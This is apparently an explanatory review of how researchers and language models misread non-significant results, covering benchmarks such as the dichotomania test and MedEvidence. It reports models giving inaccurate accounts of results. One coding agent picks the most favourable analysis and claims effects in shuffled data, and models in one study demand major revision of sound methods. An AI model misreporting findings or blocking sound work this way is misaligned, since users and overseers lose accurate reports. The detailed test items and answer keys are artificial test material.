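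It is unclear whether psychologists are making the error less often. Murphy and colleagues expected the error to become less common and estimated its rate at 82% in 2009, 85% in 2015 and 78% in 2021. The odds of the error in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, but the interval runs from 0.48 to 1.28. The odds could have roughly halved or risen by about a quarter, so this null result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

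### Whether the evidence supported the claims

Most of these teams coded wording without checking whether the data ruled out an effect that matters, so their figures are not rates of false absence claims. Murphy and colleagues object to "no effect" in principle, because they think true effects are almost never exactly zero. By their rule, "the painkiller makes no difference to pain" would be a misreading even of Trial B, which rules out any difference large enough to matter. But few of the psychologists could have defended their claims by pointing to a result like Trial B's, because none of the 599 articles stated a smallest effect that matters.

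Of the 50 medical trial abstracts that Hemming and colleagues reviewed, 48 gave a confidence interval, but only one used it in the conclusion. Twenty-eight abstracts concluded that there was no difference, 19 only repeated that the result was not significant, two favored one of the treatments, and one said that the trial was inconclusive.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the problem with ORBITA, a trial from outside their sample. It compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina, a type of chest pain. Patients who had the real procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer, with a confidence interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42.0 seconds more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 30-second improvement, which is well inside that interval. They nevertheless concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time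 by more than a placebo did, which is a false absence claim if a 30-second improvement is worth having.

Some of the 28 conclusions of no difference in the sample may have been right. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron calculated likelihood ratios for a similar group of journals, and most favoured no effect over the planned effect. That is a reason not to call all 28 conclusions errors, though it doesn't show that they were right.

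Fitzgerald compared claims with data by reproducing 876 estimates behind 135 null claims in 81 economics articles and running equivalence tests on them. The margins were generous (one was 0.2 standard deviations, larger than many published effects in economics), but between 36% and 63% of the estimates still failed. About a third came from analyses with less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

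Economists seem to know about the problem. Fitzgerald asked 62 researchers to predict the failure rate and to say what rate would be acceptable. The median prediction was 35% to 38%, and the median acceptable rate was 11% to 13%. Getting the failure rate that low would have required margins so wide that nearly three-quarters of published effects in economics would count as practically zero.

The estimates that failed are inconclusive, but many passed. Economists therefore write "no effect" whether or not their data support it, and a model that learns only from the wording cannot tell the two cases apart.

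Data can also support only half of a claim of "no effect". Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, gives an invented example from finance, a field where nobody has run an audit like Fitzgerald's. A one-step rise in a company's rating changes a measure of its performance by 0.008, with an interval from -0.018 to 0.034, and changes of 0.02 or more in either direction matter. The data rule out a harm that large but not a benefit that large. Tan admits that he read the non-significant results in his own doctoral thesis as zeros for sixteen years.

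### Researchers misread simple descriptions too

Farrar and colleagues consider the more charitable possibility that the fault is only loose language, and that scientists all understand "there was no difference" to mean "there was no significant difference". Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of significance testing, used "accept" as shorthand for failing to reject a hypothesis.

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (2016), the marketing researchers Blakeley McShane and David Gal gave other researchers short summaries of invented studies. In one, terminally ill cancer patients in group A lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and those in group B for 7.5 months. McShane and Gal asked which group had lived longer, speaking only of the patients in the study. The answer is group A, whatever the p-value, but researchers were much less likely to say so when the summary gave a p-value above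 0.05.

McShane and Gal (2017) report in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* that statisticians made the error too, answering differently depending on whether the p-value was above or below 0.05. A writer for Massive Science tried the questions and was "duped like everyone else".

McShane and Gal blame the emphasis on significance testing in training and publishing, which teaches researchers to sort evidence as either significant or not. Their results show that people with years of statistical training can overlook a difference printed in front of them, so "no difference" in a paper cannot always be shorthand for "no significant difference". The results don't show how many published researchers believe that a non-significant difference is no difference at all. Researchers have since put the same questions to language models, and the next section covers the results.

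### Null results presented as near-successes

Other authors make the opposite error and present a null result as almost a success. In *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022) searched the full texts of trial reports from 1990 to 2020 for 505 phrases of this kind. They found at least one in 49,134 reports, or 8.65%, and the share stayed stable over the three decades. The most common phrases were "marginally significant" (7,735 reports), "all but significant" (7,015) and "a nonsignificant trend" (3,442).

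Otte and colleagues also extracted 11,926 p-values that came directly after a sample of these phrases. The median was 0.06, and 68% were between 0.05 and 0.15. Authors mostly used the phrases for results that narrowly missed the threshold.

The 8.65% figure is a share of all the trial reports, including those with significant results, so it is not an error rate. The share among null results must be higher. The search also missed any wording not on the list. But the list included "failed to reach statistical significance", which is accurate if unhelpful, and Otte and colleagues did not check whether a phrase described a trial's main result or a minor one.

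Calling a result a near-success can hide that it rules out a worthwhile effect. Suppose another trial of the painkiller finds a benefit of 1.9 points with a standard error of 1. The p-value is 0.06, and many authors would write "a strong trend towards pain relief". But the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the trial rules out a benefit of 5 points. An assistant that repeated that phrase and called for a larger trial would make a missed-absence error.

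Farrar and colleagues found signs that authors choose between the two habits according to the p-value. Only 5.6% of the non-significant p-values behind their "negative" claims were between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 8% to 20% in simulations. They think this is because authors tend to call results in that range "trends" rather than negative. A model that copied this pattern would write "trend" for a p-value of 0.06 and "no effect" for one of 0.60, without considering how large an effect the confidence interval allows.

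### Whether models pick up these habits

The largest study of models and null results looks at the hypotheses that models propose rather than the results they report. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each one, they extracted the question that the researchers had set out to answer, its background and the researchers' own hypotheses. They then gave the question and background to 26 language models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the researchers had proposed.

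Bao and colleagues counted how often these included a "substantive null", a prediction that an expected effect is absent. They did not count null hypotheses that researchers state only to reject them. In one of their examples, researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their dislike of the opposing party. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted that it would reduce that dislike, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were.

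The researchers proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Neither giving models the paper's introduction nor letting one model search the web closed the gap. The result also held for 10,000 journal articles published in 2026, where researchers proposed a substantive null in about 1.0% of articles and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

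Some researchers had preliminary results when they chose their hypotheses, and others may have rewritten theirs after seeing the data, which may explain part of the gap. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no background text could give a model that knowledge. The comparison still shows that models rarely suggest an absence unprompted, which matters to anyone who uses them to plan research.

It doesn't show how a model would report a null result it has been given. A model might never predict that a painkiller will fail, yet still describe Trial A as proof that it did. The two kinds of evidence also lead to different predictions. If models copy researchers' wording, they should make many false absence claims, but if they are generally reluctant to say "no effect", they should make few of those and more missed absences.

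In a check that comes closer to testing how results are reported, Bao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content. The proportion of null statements stayed the same, which suggests that polishing doesn't delete null results. But their classifier counts both "no significant difference" and "no difference" as null statements, so it would not have detected the model changing one to the other.

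Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI-assisted research may be one reason, but Bao and colleagues did not identify which researchers had used AI. They note that a shift towards topics with very large data sets could have the same effect, because large studies produce fewer non-significant findings.

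### Possible causes

Publication bias is the most obvious possible source of error, and there is little doubt that it exists. Researchers and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) measures how far the literature overrepresents positive findings with a "null result gap", estimated at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. Chauhan also argues that a system that automatically retrieves papers, generates ideas and evaluates them could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18. Chauhan bases that number on rough assumptions about each stage, not on measurements of a working system.

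The evidence that publication bias causes errors in models is much weaker. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) lists as future research a test that would compare the share of positive results in the journals of several medical fields with the true success rate in trial registries, then check whether models make larger errors in the fields where the two differ most. The paper suggests that such a correlation would show that publication bias directly causes the errors. The correlation would be useful evidence, but fields with more publication bias may also have smaller studies or harder questions, and either could cause errors too. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of null results.

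The wording of published papers is a more plausible source of false absence claims than publication bias, though none of these studies traced a model's misreading back to its training text. Publication bias is a poor explanation because if journals published every null result and authors kept describing them as psychologists do now, the training text would contain more examples of "no effect" in place of "not significant". Publication bias could explain why models seldom propose null hypotheses and why they might overestimate how many treatments work.

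Human preference ratings are another possible cause. After training a "base" model to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer agreeable or exciting ideas, their ratings could train a model to avoid proposing that nothing will happen. Bao and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as a kind of sycophancy, although the models in this test were given no user opinion to agree with.

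To test this explanation, Bao and colleagues compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls, while the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. They found no consistent pattern and suggested that models may instead lose rare forms of reasoning when they compress their training data.

"No consistent pattern" is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the further training has no effect. Two of the three models showed large drops. If OLMo proposed nulls as rarely as the other models did, in at most 35 of 10,000 cases (0.35%), then a 3% difference is about one case, which is closer to a tie than a reversal. Three models are too few to settle whether the training has an effect. Instruction tuning also involves more than preference ratings, so even a consistent drop would not have shown that the ratings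 caused it.

Preference ratings may also encourage false claims that an effect is absent. Hunsberger and colleagues found that confident wording is more convincing to readers, so raters may prefer "the painkiller doesn't work" to "the trial was too small to tell". Bao and colleagues' comparison cannot test this because it covers only hypotheses. A direct test would compare how a model reports the results of Trial A and Trial B before and after training on preference ratings.

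## Check how a model reads a single study

The most direct way to check whether a model misreads null results is to give it one study's result and ask what it means. Several teams have done this since 2024. The most detailed test used models that developers have since replaced, and the tests of newer models are small. These tests are therefore more useful for identifying which errors to look for than for estimating how often current models make them.

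### Either side of 0.05

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave language models the three questions that McShane and Gal had earlier put to researchers. Dichotomania is the habit of sorting results into significant and non-significant and treating the two groups as opposites.

The first question, about description, asks whether the cancer patients in group A (8.2 months on average) or group B (7.5) lived longer. The question has two versions, and only one starts each possible answer with a reminder that the answer concerns just the people in this study.

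The second question is about prediction. In an invented trial, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The model chooses whether a new patient is more, less or equally likely to recover on drug A compared with drug B, or whether this "cannot be determined". The third question is about which drug to recommend, based on the same trial. The model can choose drug A, drug B or no difference between them.

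McShane and colleagues changed only the p-value, using ten values from 0.01 to about 0.27. Four were just above or below the usual thresholds: 0.049, 0.051, 0.099 and 0.101. In August and September 2024, they asked 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every version of each question 100 times. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

The table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose group A or drug A, which McShane and colleagues count as correct at every p-value. Each cell lists the results for p-values of 0.049, 0.051 and 0.101, in that order. The description column is for the version without the reminder.

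| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100, 94, 79 | 100, 31, 0 | 100, 99, 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100, 100, 90 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 1, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98, 97, 12 | 100, 4, 0 | 100, 63, 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100, 100, 8 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 7, 0 |
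| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 100, 100, 99 | 75, 23, 7 | 71, 25, 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 99, 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100, 2, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 80, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100, 100, 0 | 100, 93, 0 | 100, 1, 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| o3-mini | 100, 94, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 18, 0 |

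Answers changed most sharply on the prediction question. At p = 0.049, every model except Gemini 1.0 Pro chose drug A all 100 times. At p = 0.051, eight of the 13 models chose it four times or fewer. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest Claude model in the test, did worse than Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest.

The 0.05 threshold made less difference to the description question. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human*, an article from McShane's university, reports that models answered it correctly "much less often" at 0.051 than at 0.049. Without the reminder, only two of the original 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, showed this drop. Several others still did well at 0.051 but failed at around 0.10.

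The reminder helped some models a great deal, though it had made little difference to researchers in the earlier experiments. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at p = 0.051 from 0 to 100, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at p = 0.101 from 8 to 100. But it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score at p = 0.099 from 100 to 59. Still, anyone who only wants to know what happened to the people in a study should tell the assistant so.

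### How often the models claimed "no difference"

A wrong answer in this test can be a false claim of absence, such as "no different", or a refusal to decide. McShane and colleagues counted the "no different" answers to the description question across all p-values and prompts. Each model answered 3,000 times with the reminder and 3,000 times without it.

The models chose "no different" in 5,080 of about 72,000 answers, or 7%. All of these answers are wrong, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. The counts with and without the reminder were 776 and 1,566 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 336 and 180 for Claude 3 Opus, 160 and 141 for Claude 3 Haiku, 57 and 242 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 63 and 78 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 11 and 588 for GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 770 times and GPT-4o 110 times, all without the reminder. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 chose it once each.

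Claude 3.5 Sonnet is missing from that list, so its zeros on the description question must come from "cannot be determined" answers. If only correct answers counted, it would score much like Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered "no different" more than half the time without the reminder.

False absence claims were rare on the prediction question. Only 180 of the 12 models' about 36,000 answers were "equally likely", and 168 of those came from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nearly all the answers that McShane and colleagues marked wrong were "cannot be determined".

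The decision question did not let the models answer that they could not determine which drug was better, and the same models then claimed that there was no difference. At p = 0.051, Claude 3 Opus almost always answered that it could not determine which drug was better. When asked which drug to advise on the same data, it chose "no difference" all 100 times. A user who demands a choice between "works" and "doesn't work" may get a false claim that there is no effect from a model that would otherwise have called the trial inconclusive.

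### Is "cannot be determined" wrong?

McShane and colleagues argue that drug A is the correct prediction at every p-value. In the question, nobody has studied the drugs before, which they take to mean that all true differences were equally plausible at the outset (a flat prior).

Write θ for the true difference in recovery rates, d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error. With a flat prior, θ has an approximately normal distribution centred on d with standard deviation SE. The probability that drug A is better is therefore:

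P(θ > 0) = Φ(d / SE)

The two-sided p-value is 2 × [1 - Φ(d / SE)], so:

P(θ > 0) = 1 - p/2

This gives 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. Even at p = 0.26, the highest value in the drug questions, the probability is 87%. Another measure in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, leads to the same conclusion. The S-value expresses a p-value as a number of coin tosses that all come up heads, which is 4.35 for 0.049 and 4.29 for 0.051.

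The evidence barely changes between the two p-values, so it doesn't justify GPT-4's switch from choosing drug A 100 times to choosing it once. A rule that calls a drug better only when the probability reaches 97.5% could produce such a jump, but nothing in the question requires that standard. The finding that models depend too heavily on the threshold therefore holds even if the answer key is wrong.

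The answer key itself is open to doubt. A flat prior treats a difference of 40 percentage points as no less plausible than a difference of 4, and a lack of earlier studies is no reason to believe that. Suppose instead that exactly no difference and some difference are equally likely at the start. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites a limit on how strongly a p-value can favour an effect in such a comparison. The largest possible Bayes factor is:

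1 / (-e × p × ln p)

At both 0.049 and 0.051 this is about 2.5, so the probability that the drugs differ at all is at most 71%. Someone who reasons this way could fairly say the trial does not determine which drug is better.

The confidence interval supports that answer too. The observed difference of 8 points implies a 95% interval from just below zero to 16 points if p = 0.051, and from just above zero to 16 points if p = 0.049. If the smallest difference that matters is 5 points, both trials are inconclusive about whether drug A is better by enough to matter. As Tanboga argues, the p-value alone can't classify a trial, and the question includes neither an interval nor a smallest difference that matters. The best answer, which the options don't include, is that drug A is probably better but the trial can't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

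"Cannot be determined" is therefore a defensible answer if a model gives it consistently, but it is hard to defend if the model chose drug A every time when the p-value was 0.049. "Equally likely" is wrong in every case, because the data fit an 8-point benefit better than no benefit.

The answer keys for the other two questions are sound. The description question needs only a comparison of two averages. In the decision question, a doctor has to prescribe something, and drug A is the better bet if the drugs have similar costs and side effects.

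### What the test leaves out

None of the questions describes a study like Trial B, which rules out an effect large enough to matter. The test can therefore catch a model that claims absence without enough evidence, but not one that fails to recognize evidence of absence. The expected answer was also always the first option, so a model that always picked it would have scored 100%.

Claude 3 Haiku scored 100 in every cell of the table, but it chose "no different" 301 times on the description question, nearly always at p-values that the table leaves out. A tester should also try p-values well above the threshold and change the order of the options.

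The 100 repetitions show how consistently a model answers one question, not how it would handle 100 different studies. McShane and colleagues also told the models to reply with only an option's letter, so most of them could not work through the problem first. That probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because o3-mini reasons before answering and still failed.

Users are also more likely to paste in an abstract than bare numbers, and the abstract may push the model towards a conclusion. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that about 60% of abstracts in a sample of trials with a non-significant main result contained "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the result justifies.

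### Warning the model about p-values

McShane and colleagues also tried adding guidance to the prompt. One version listed the six principles that the American Statistical Association published in 2016 to correct misuse of p-values. Another gave only the third, which warns against basing conclusions solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

Neither version solved the problem, and some models got worse. On the prediction question at p = 0.051, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 99 to 10 with all six principles and to 13 with the third alone. Without the principles, Claude 3 Haiku had chosen drug A every time. With all six, it chose it 100 times at 0.049 and never at 0.051, so the guidance introduced the error it was meant to prevent. McShane and colleagues suspect that mentioning significance and thresholds led the models to give them more weight.

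With only the third principle added, Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose drug A, even at p = 0.01. McShane and colleagues call this inexplicable, but it looks less bad if "cannot be determined" counts as a defensible answer. The model was at least consistent on both sides of the threshold, though very cautious, since under a flat prior a p-value of 0.01 gives a 99.5% probability that drug A is better.

The guidance helped o3-mini somewhat. On the description question without the reminder, its score at p = 0.099 rose from 16 to 38 with all six principles and to 87 with the third alone. On the prediction question at p = 0.051, its score rose from 0 to 1 with all six and to 37 with the third alone. But o3-mini was still far from reliable, and its decisions hardly changed.

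When McShane and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, the explanations often relied on statistical significance. GPT-4o justified opposite conclusions for p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 by comparing each with 0.05. In a few other runs without any p-value, it criticized the summary for not reporting whether the difference was significant.

McShane and colleagues doubted that bigger models or more human feedback would fix this error. Their results are a reason to test newer models, but they can't show that those models still make it.

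### Recognising a misreading and avoiding one

Two studies asked models to judge false statements about statistical tests, taken from or based on the list by Greenland and colleagues. Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, counted 26 misreadings in that list and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4. One prompt explained that the statement was about significance testing. The other asked only whether it was true or false. Converted from percentages, the results out of 26 were:

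| Model | Rejected, with context | Rejected, without context | Fully correct explanation, with context | Fully correct explanation, without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 17 | 21 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 17 | 23 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 18 |

Weise and colleagues conclude that the prompt mattered more than the model. That is true of the two Llama models, which lost eight or nine correct rejections without the context, but GPT-4 lost only two. Without context, the models did worst on statements about power, rejecting half of them, but there were only two such statements.

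GPT-4 rejected nearly all the misreadings here, but in McShane and colleagues' test it changed its prediction almost completely when the p-value crossed 0.05. A model can evidently recognise a described error and still make it when reading a result. Quizzing a model on definitions is therefore a poor substitute for giving it a study to interpret.

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 preprint, examined the explanations more closely by testing six configurations of language models through their ordinary user interfaces. The models received the 25 statements either all at once or one at a time. With some prompts they had to correct each statement, and with others they only had to label it correct or incorrect.

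The models rejected most of the statements. They accepted far fewer false ones when they saw the statements one at a time, and some configurations then made no labelling errors. But even when a model correctly rejected a statement, its explanation often introduced a new fallacy. Common ones included playing down the assumptions behind a test, reading intervals overconfidently, applying thresholds as a ritual, and "null privileging", which means favouring the hypothesis of no effect over other values.

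Null privileging matters most for false absence claims. For example, a model could correctly say that a high p-value doesn't prove there is no effect, but then tell the user to assume there is none until a significant result appears. For Trial C, that advice would favour zero over the 6-point benefit, which fits the data best. Graders should therefore read a model's explanation as well as its label.

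Every statement in both studies was false, so a model could have scored 100% by rejecting everything. When given context, Llama 3.1 8B rejected all 26 statements but explained only 21 of them fully correctly, so its perfect score is partly due to that design. The studies also can't show whether a model would wrongly reject a sound claim, such as "Trial B rules out a benefit of 5 points".

### When the model runs the analysis

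Models increasingly calculate results as well as interpret them. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, Staudt (2026) gave survey data on 134 Swiss schoolchildren to seven models and asked them whether riding a kick scooter was associated with knee pain. Three were commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), and four ran on a local computer (Phi 4, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 4 Scout).

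All seven models chose the chi-squared test, which was suitable. Only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude worked out the correct number of children and rebuilt the table of results. The other four got the sample size wrong, so their later calculations did not describe the actual data.

Staudt concluded that none of the models could replace statistical software, mainly because none applied Yates' correction, an adjustment for small tables. The p-value is 0.12 with the correction, but the three strongest models reported the uncorrected value, 0.07. The correction hardly matters for interpreting the study, because the survey is inconclusive either way. Of the 114 children who rode scooters, 59 had knee pain, compared with 6 of the 20 who didn't. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 44, so "no association" would be a false absence claim.

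Staudt's grades don't show whether any model made that claim. Gemini and Claude received top marks for interpretation, partly for discussing how few children did not ride scooters. But Phi 4 and Apertus did too, despite using the wrong sample size, so the criterion was not very demanding. The grading criteria did not include a confidence interval or a smallest effect that matters. The study also used one data set, one prompt and one grader, and it is better evidence about whether models can calculate than about how they read null results.

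Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested an agent that writes and runs its own analysis code. They gave the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex set to high reasoning effort, 11 real data sets, each with a yes-or-no question. It answered on a scale from 0 (strong "no") to 100 (strong "yes"). To create cases with a known answer, they shuffled each column independently, which destroyed any real relationship between columns. They ran the agent 100 times on shuffled versions of each data set.

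The agent usually leaned towards "no", with average scores on the shuffled data between 7 and 32, but it sometimes gave a confident "yes". One question was whether having children reduces extramarital affairs. In the shuffled data, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7% of those with children. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. It still concluded that the data provided evidence of a reduction, and scored its answer 80.

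These numbers show almost no difference, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 9 points to an increase of about 7. The agent claimed an effect that the data did not support, apparently because it read a high p-value as strong evidence. This mistake is different from falsely claiming an absence or missing a real one.

In other runs, the agent tried several analyses and relied on the most favourable one. On shuffled data about chimpanzees cracking nuts, age and help from other chimpanzees had no significant effect, but sex had a p-value of 0.012. The agent called this a "weak yes" and gave it a score of 60. Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the agent's "yes" answers on shuffled data to either misreading p-values or picking the most significant analysis.

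The instructions may have encouraged a different error, treating an inconclusive study as evidence of absence, because they told the agent to answer "no" when variables lacked evidence of a relationship. Rewolinski and colleagues make a similar leap when they describe five of the real data sets as having "no signal", largely because the agent leaned towards "no". A tester who wants to catch false claims of absence needs to let the agent answer "inconclusive" as well as "no".

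The agent also had trouble with effects that were real but small. When Rewolinski and colleagues created outcomes in which the other variables explained just 1% of the variation, the agent's average answer moved to "yes" for two data sets, one on red cards in football and one on mortgage approvals. That answer is correct about whether a relationship exists, but it would mislead a user who wants to know whether the relationship matters.

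A second agent could not reliably identify unstable conclusions. It reviewed each analysis and estimated how often repeating it would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, the correlation between its estimates and the actual rate was only 0.18. Repeating the analysis is therefore a better check than asking an agent how stable the conclusion is. For eight of the 11 data sets, five to ten runs were usually enough to settle the result.

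Pressure from users explains little of this behaviour. Some prompts began with a strong belief that the answer was "yes" or "no", and others had irrelevant changes such as renamed columns. On the original data, the type of change accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in the agent's scores.

### Signs of too much caution

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could tell sound research methods from flawed ones. They wrote ten excerpts from clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. They collected 4,200 reviews, varying the wording of the request and the user's stated expertise.

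The models judged a flawed excerpt to be sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews, all by OpenAI's models. They recommended major revision of a corrected excerpt much more often, in 14.5% of reviews by Anthropic's models and 48.8% of reviews by OpenAI's. Both rates were higher in the companies' consumer products than through the developer interface, so a test through the developer interface may understate how often ordinary users see this.

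The 2,100 reviews covered only ten flaws, so the low rate of false reassurance is less conclusive than it may seem. If those ten were a random sample of the flaws reviewers meet, a model that caught all ten could still miss up to 26% of such flaws, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

The excessive criticism resembles a missed absence, since in both cases the model treats good evidence as doubtful. A model with this habit might tell a user that Trial B needs more patients even though the trial has already ruled out a 5-point benefit. But Furtmann and Gerard tested models on descriptions of methods and asked for reviews, which invites criticism. Their results are a good reason to look for missed absences in these models, but they don't show how often the models would misread a null result.

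An informal exercise gives a little evidence about newer models. MIT Media Lab's *Interpreting a Preregistered Null Result* describes a well-powered, preregistered trial that found no significant effect. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each chose eight times among six ways to proceed. In 23 of the 24 answers, they chose to reanalyse the data with Bayesian methods to measure the support for no effect. In the other, GPT-5.4 mini chose to publish the result as strong evidence against the effect. No model chose to call the result inconclusive or to run a large replication first.

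That is a sensible pattern, and some of the explanations correctly distinguished absence of evidence from evidence of absence. But the scenario described the null result as credible and gave the models no estimate or interval to interpret, so it can't show whether they would call Trial A inconclusive and accept that Trial B rules out a 5-point benefit.

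## Check how a model summarises a body of evidence

Users often ask an assistant about a treatment that several trials have tested. Even if the assistant reads each trial correctly, it can make mistakes when it combines their results. The benefit of streptokinase, for example, became clear only when researchers pooled the early trials.

### The MedEvidence benchmark

The most detailed test of this skill is MedEvidence. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question was about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models received the studies the reviewers had used, as full texts where freely available and otherwise as abstracts. They explained their reasoning and then chose one of five answers. Polzak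 and colleagues (2026) added a 25th model and a comparison with clinicians in a second version, published at the ICLR conference.

The five answers separate cases that a yes-or-no test would merge. For each answer, recall is the share of questions with that correct answer that the models got right.

| Correct answer | What the Cochrane reviewers had concluded | Models' recall |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower | The treatment changes the outcome, or may change it | Best |
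| No difference | There was "no difference" or "no significant difference" | Slightly lower |
| Insufficient data | No study provided enough data to analyse | Slightly lower |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion | Lowest |

The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of questions correctly (95% interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. These percentages seem to be based on only 250 of the questions, because they are all multiples of 0.4% and the results by source type fit that total. The scoring was also strict about format. DeepSeek V3 lost a mark for putting a correct answer in bold, and one small medical model scored zero because it never used the required format.

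Three outside clinicians each answered 20 questions, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72% accuracy. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lag behind experts. But the clinicians gave only 60 answers between them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. DeepSeek V3's score falls within that range, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Every model did poorly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues found that models with an overall accuracy above 40% rarely chose this answer and often confused it with "no difference". Because these models chose "uncertain effect" so rarely, false claims of absence were probably more common than missed absences.

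### How models arrive at the wrong answer

Some models only check whether any study found a significant difference. One question compares two ways of giving fluids during surgery, a restrictive approach and one guided by measurements of the patient. In one trial, 15% of patients on restrictive fluids had major complications, compared with 5% of the others (p = 0.27). In another, the figures were 8% and 2% (p = 0.36). Two other trials also found no significant difference, and in one of them the numbers of patients with complications were nearly identical. GPT-4.1 answered "no difference", citing the lack of any significant result. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain, and only one of 24 models gave that answer.

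This method also misses effects that appear only when trials are pooled. Three trials tested whether untrained bystanders should give continuous chest compressions or pause for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference" because survival was similar in all three. But when the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%.

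DeepSeek R1 made a different mistake with two trials of donepezil, a drug for memory problems, in people with multiple sclerosis. Both favoured the drug, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.097. The model called these results conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". Combining the two p-values with equal weight gives about 0.008, so together the trials are stronger evidence of a benefit than either is alone. The reviewers' own analysis found a significant improvement.

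Llama 4 Scout treated missing data as evidence of no difference when asked whether a bowel examination using dye causes more adverse events than an ordinary one. One study mentioned that there had been no complications, and most of the others did not discuss adverse events. The model's response included this information but still concluded "no difference". The correct answer was "insufficient data", because the reviewers had found no study that reported on the comparison. A patient who relied on the model's answer would think that researchers had compared the risks.

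A trial of feeding checks in 87 premature babies recorded two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. Of 24 models, only DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "uncertain effect", explaining that the sample and the number of cases were too small for a firm conclusion.

### Agreement between the studies

Polzak and colleagues also measured how many of the studies behind each question agreed with the review. They showed DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the reviewers'. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of questions right when all the studies agreed and 41% when none did.

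When all the studies agree with the review, a model can answer correctly by repeating their findings. When none of them agree, the reviewers must have either pooled results that were individually inconclusive, as with chest compressions, or distrusted the studies. For example, a trial of the drug doxepin reported significantly less fatigue in patients with Parkinson's disease, but the reviewers thought 12 patients were too few to judge. All 24 models got this question wrong. DeepSeek R1 accepted the result without mentioning the trial's size.

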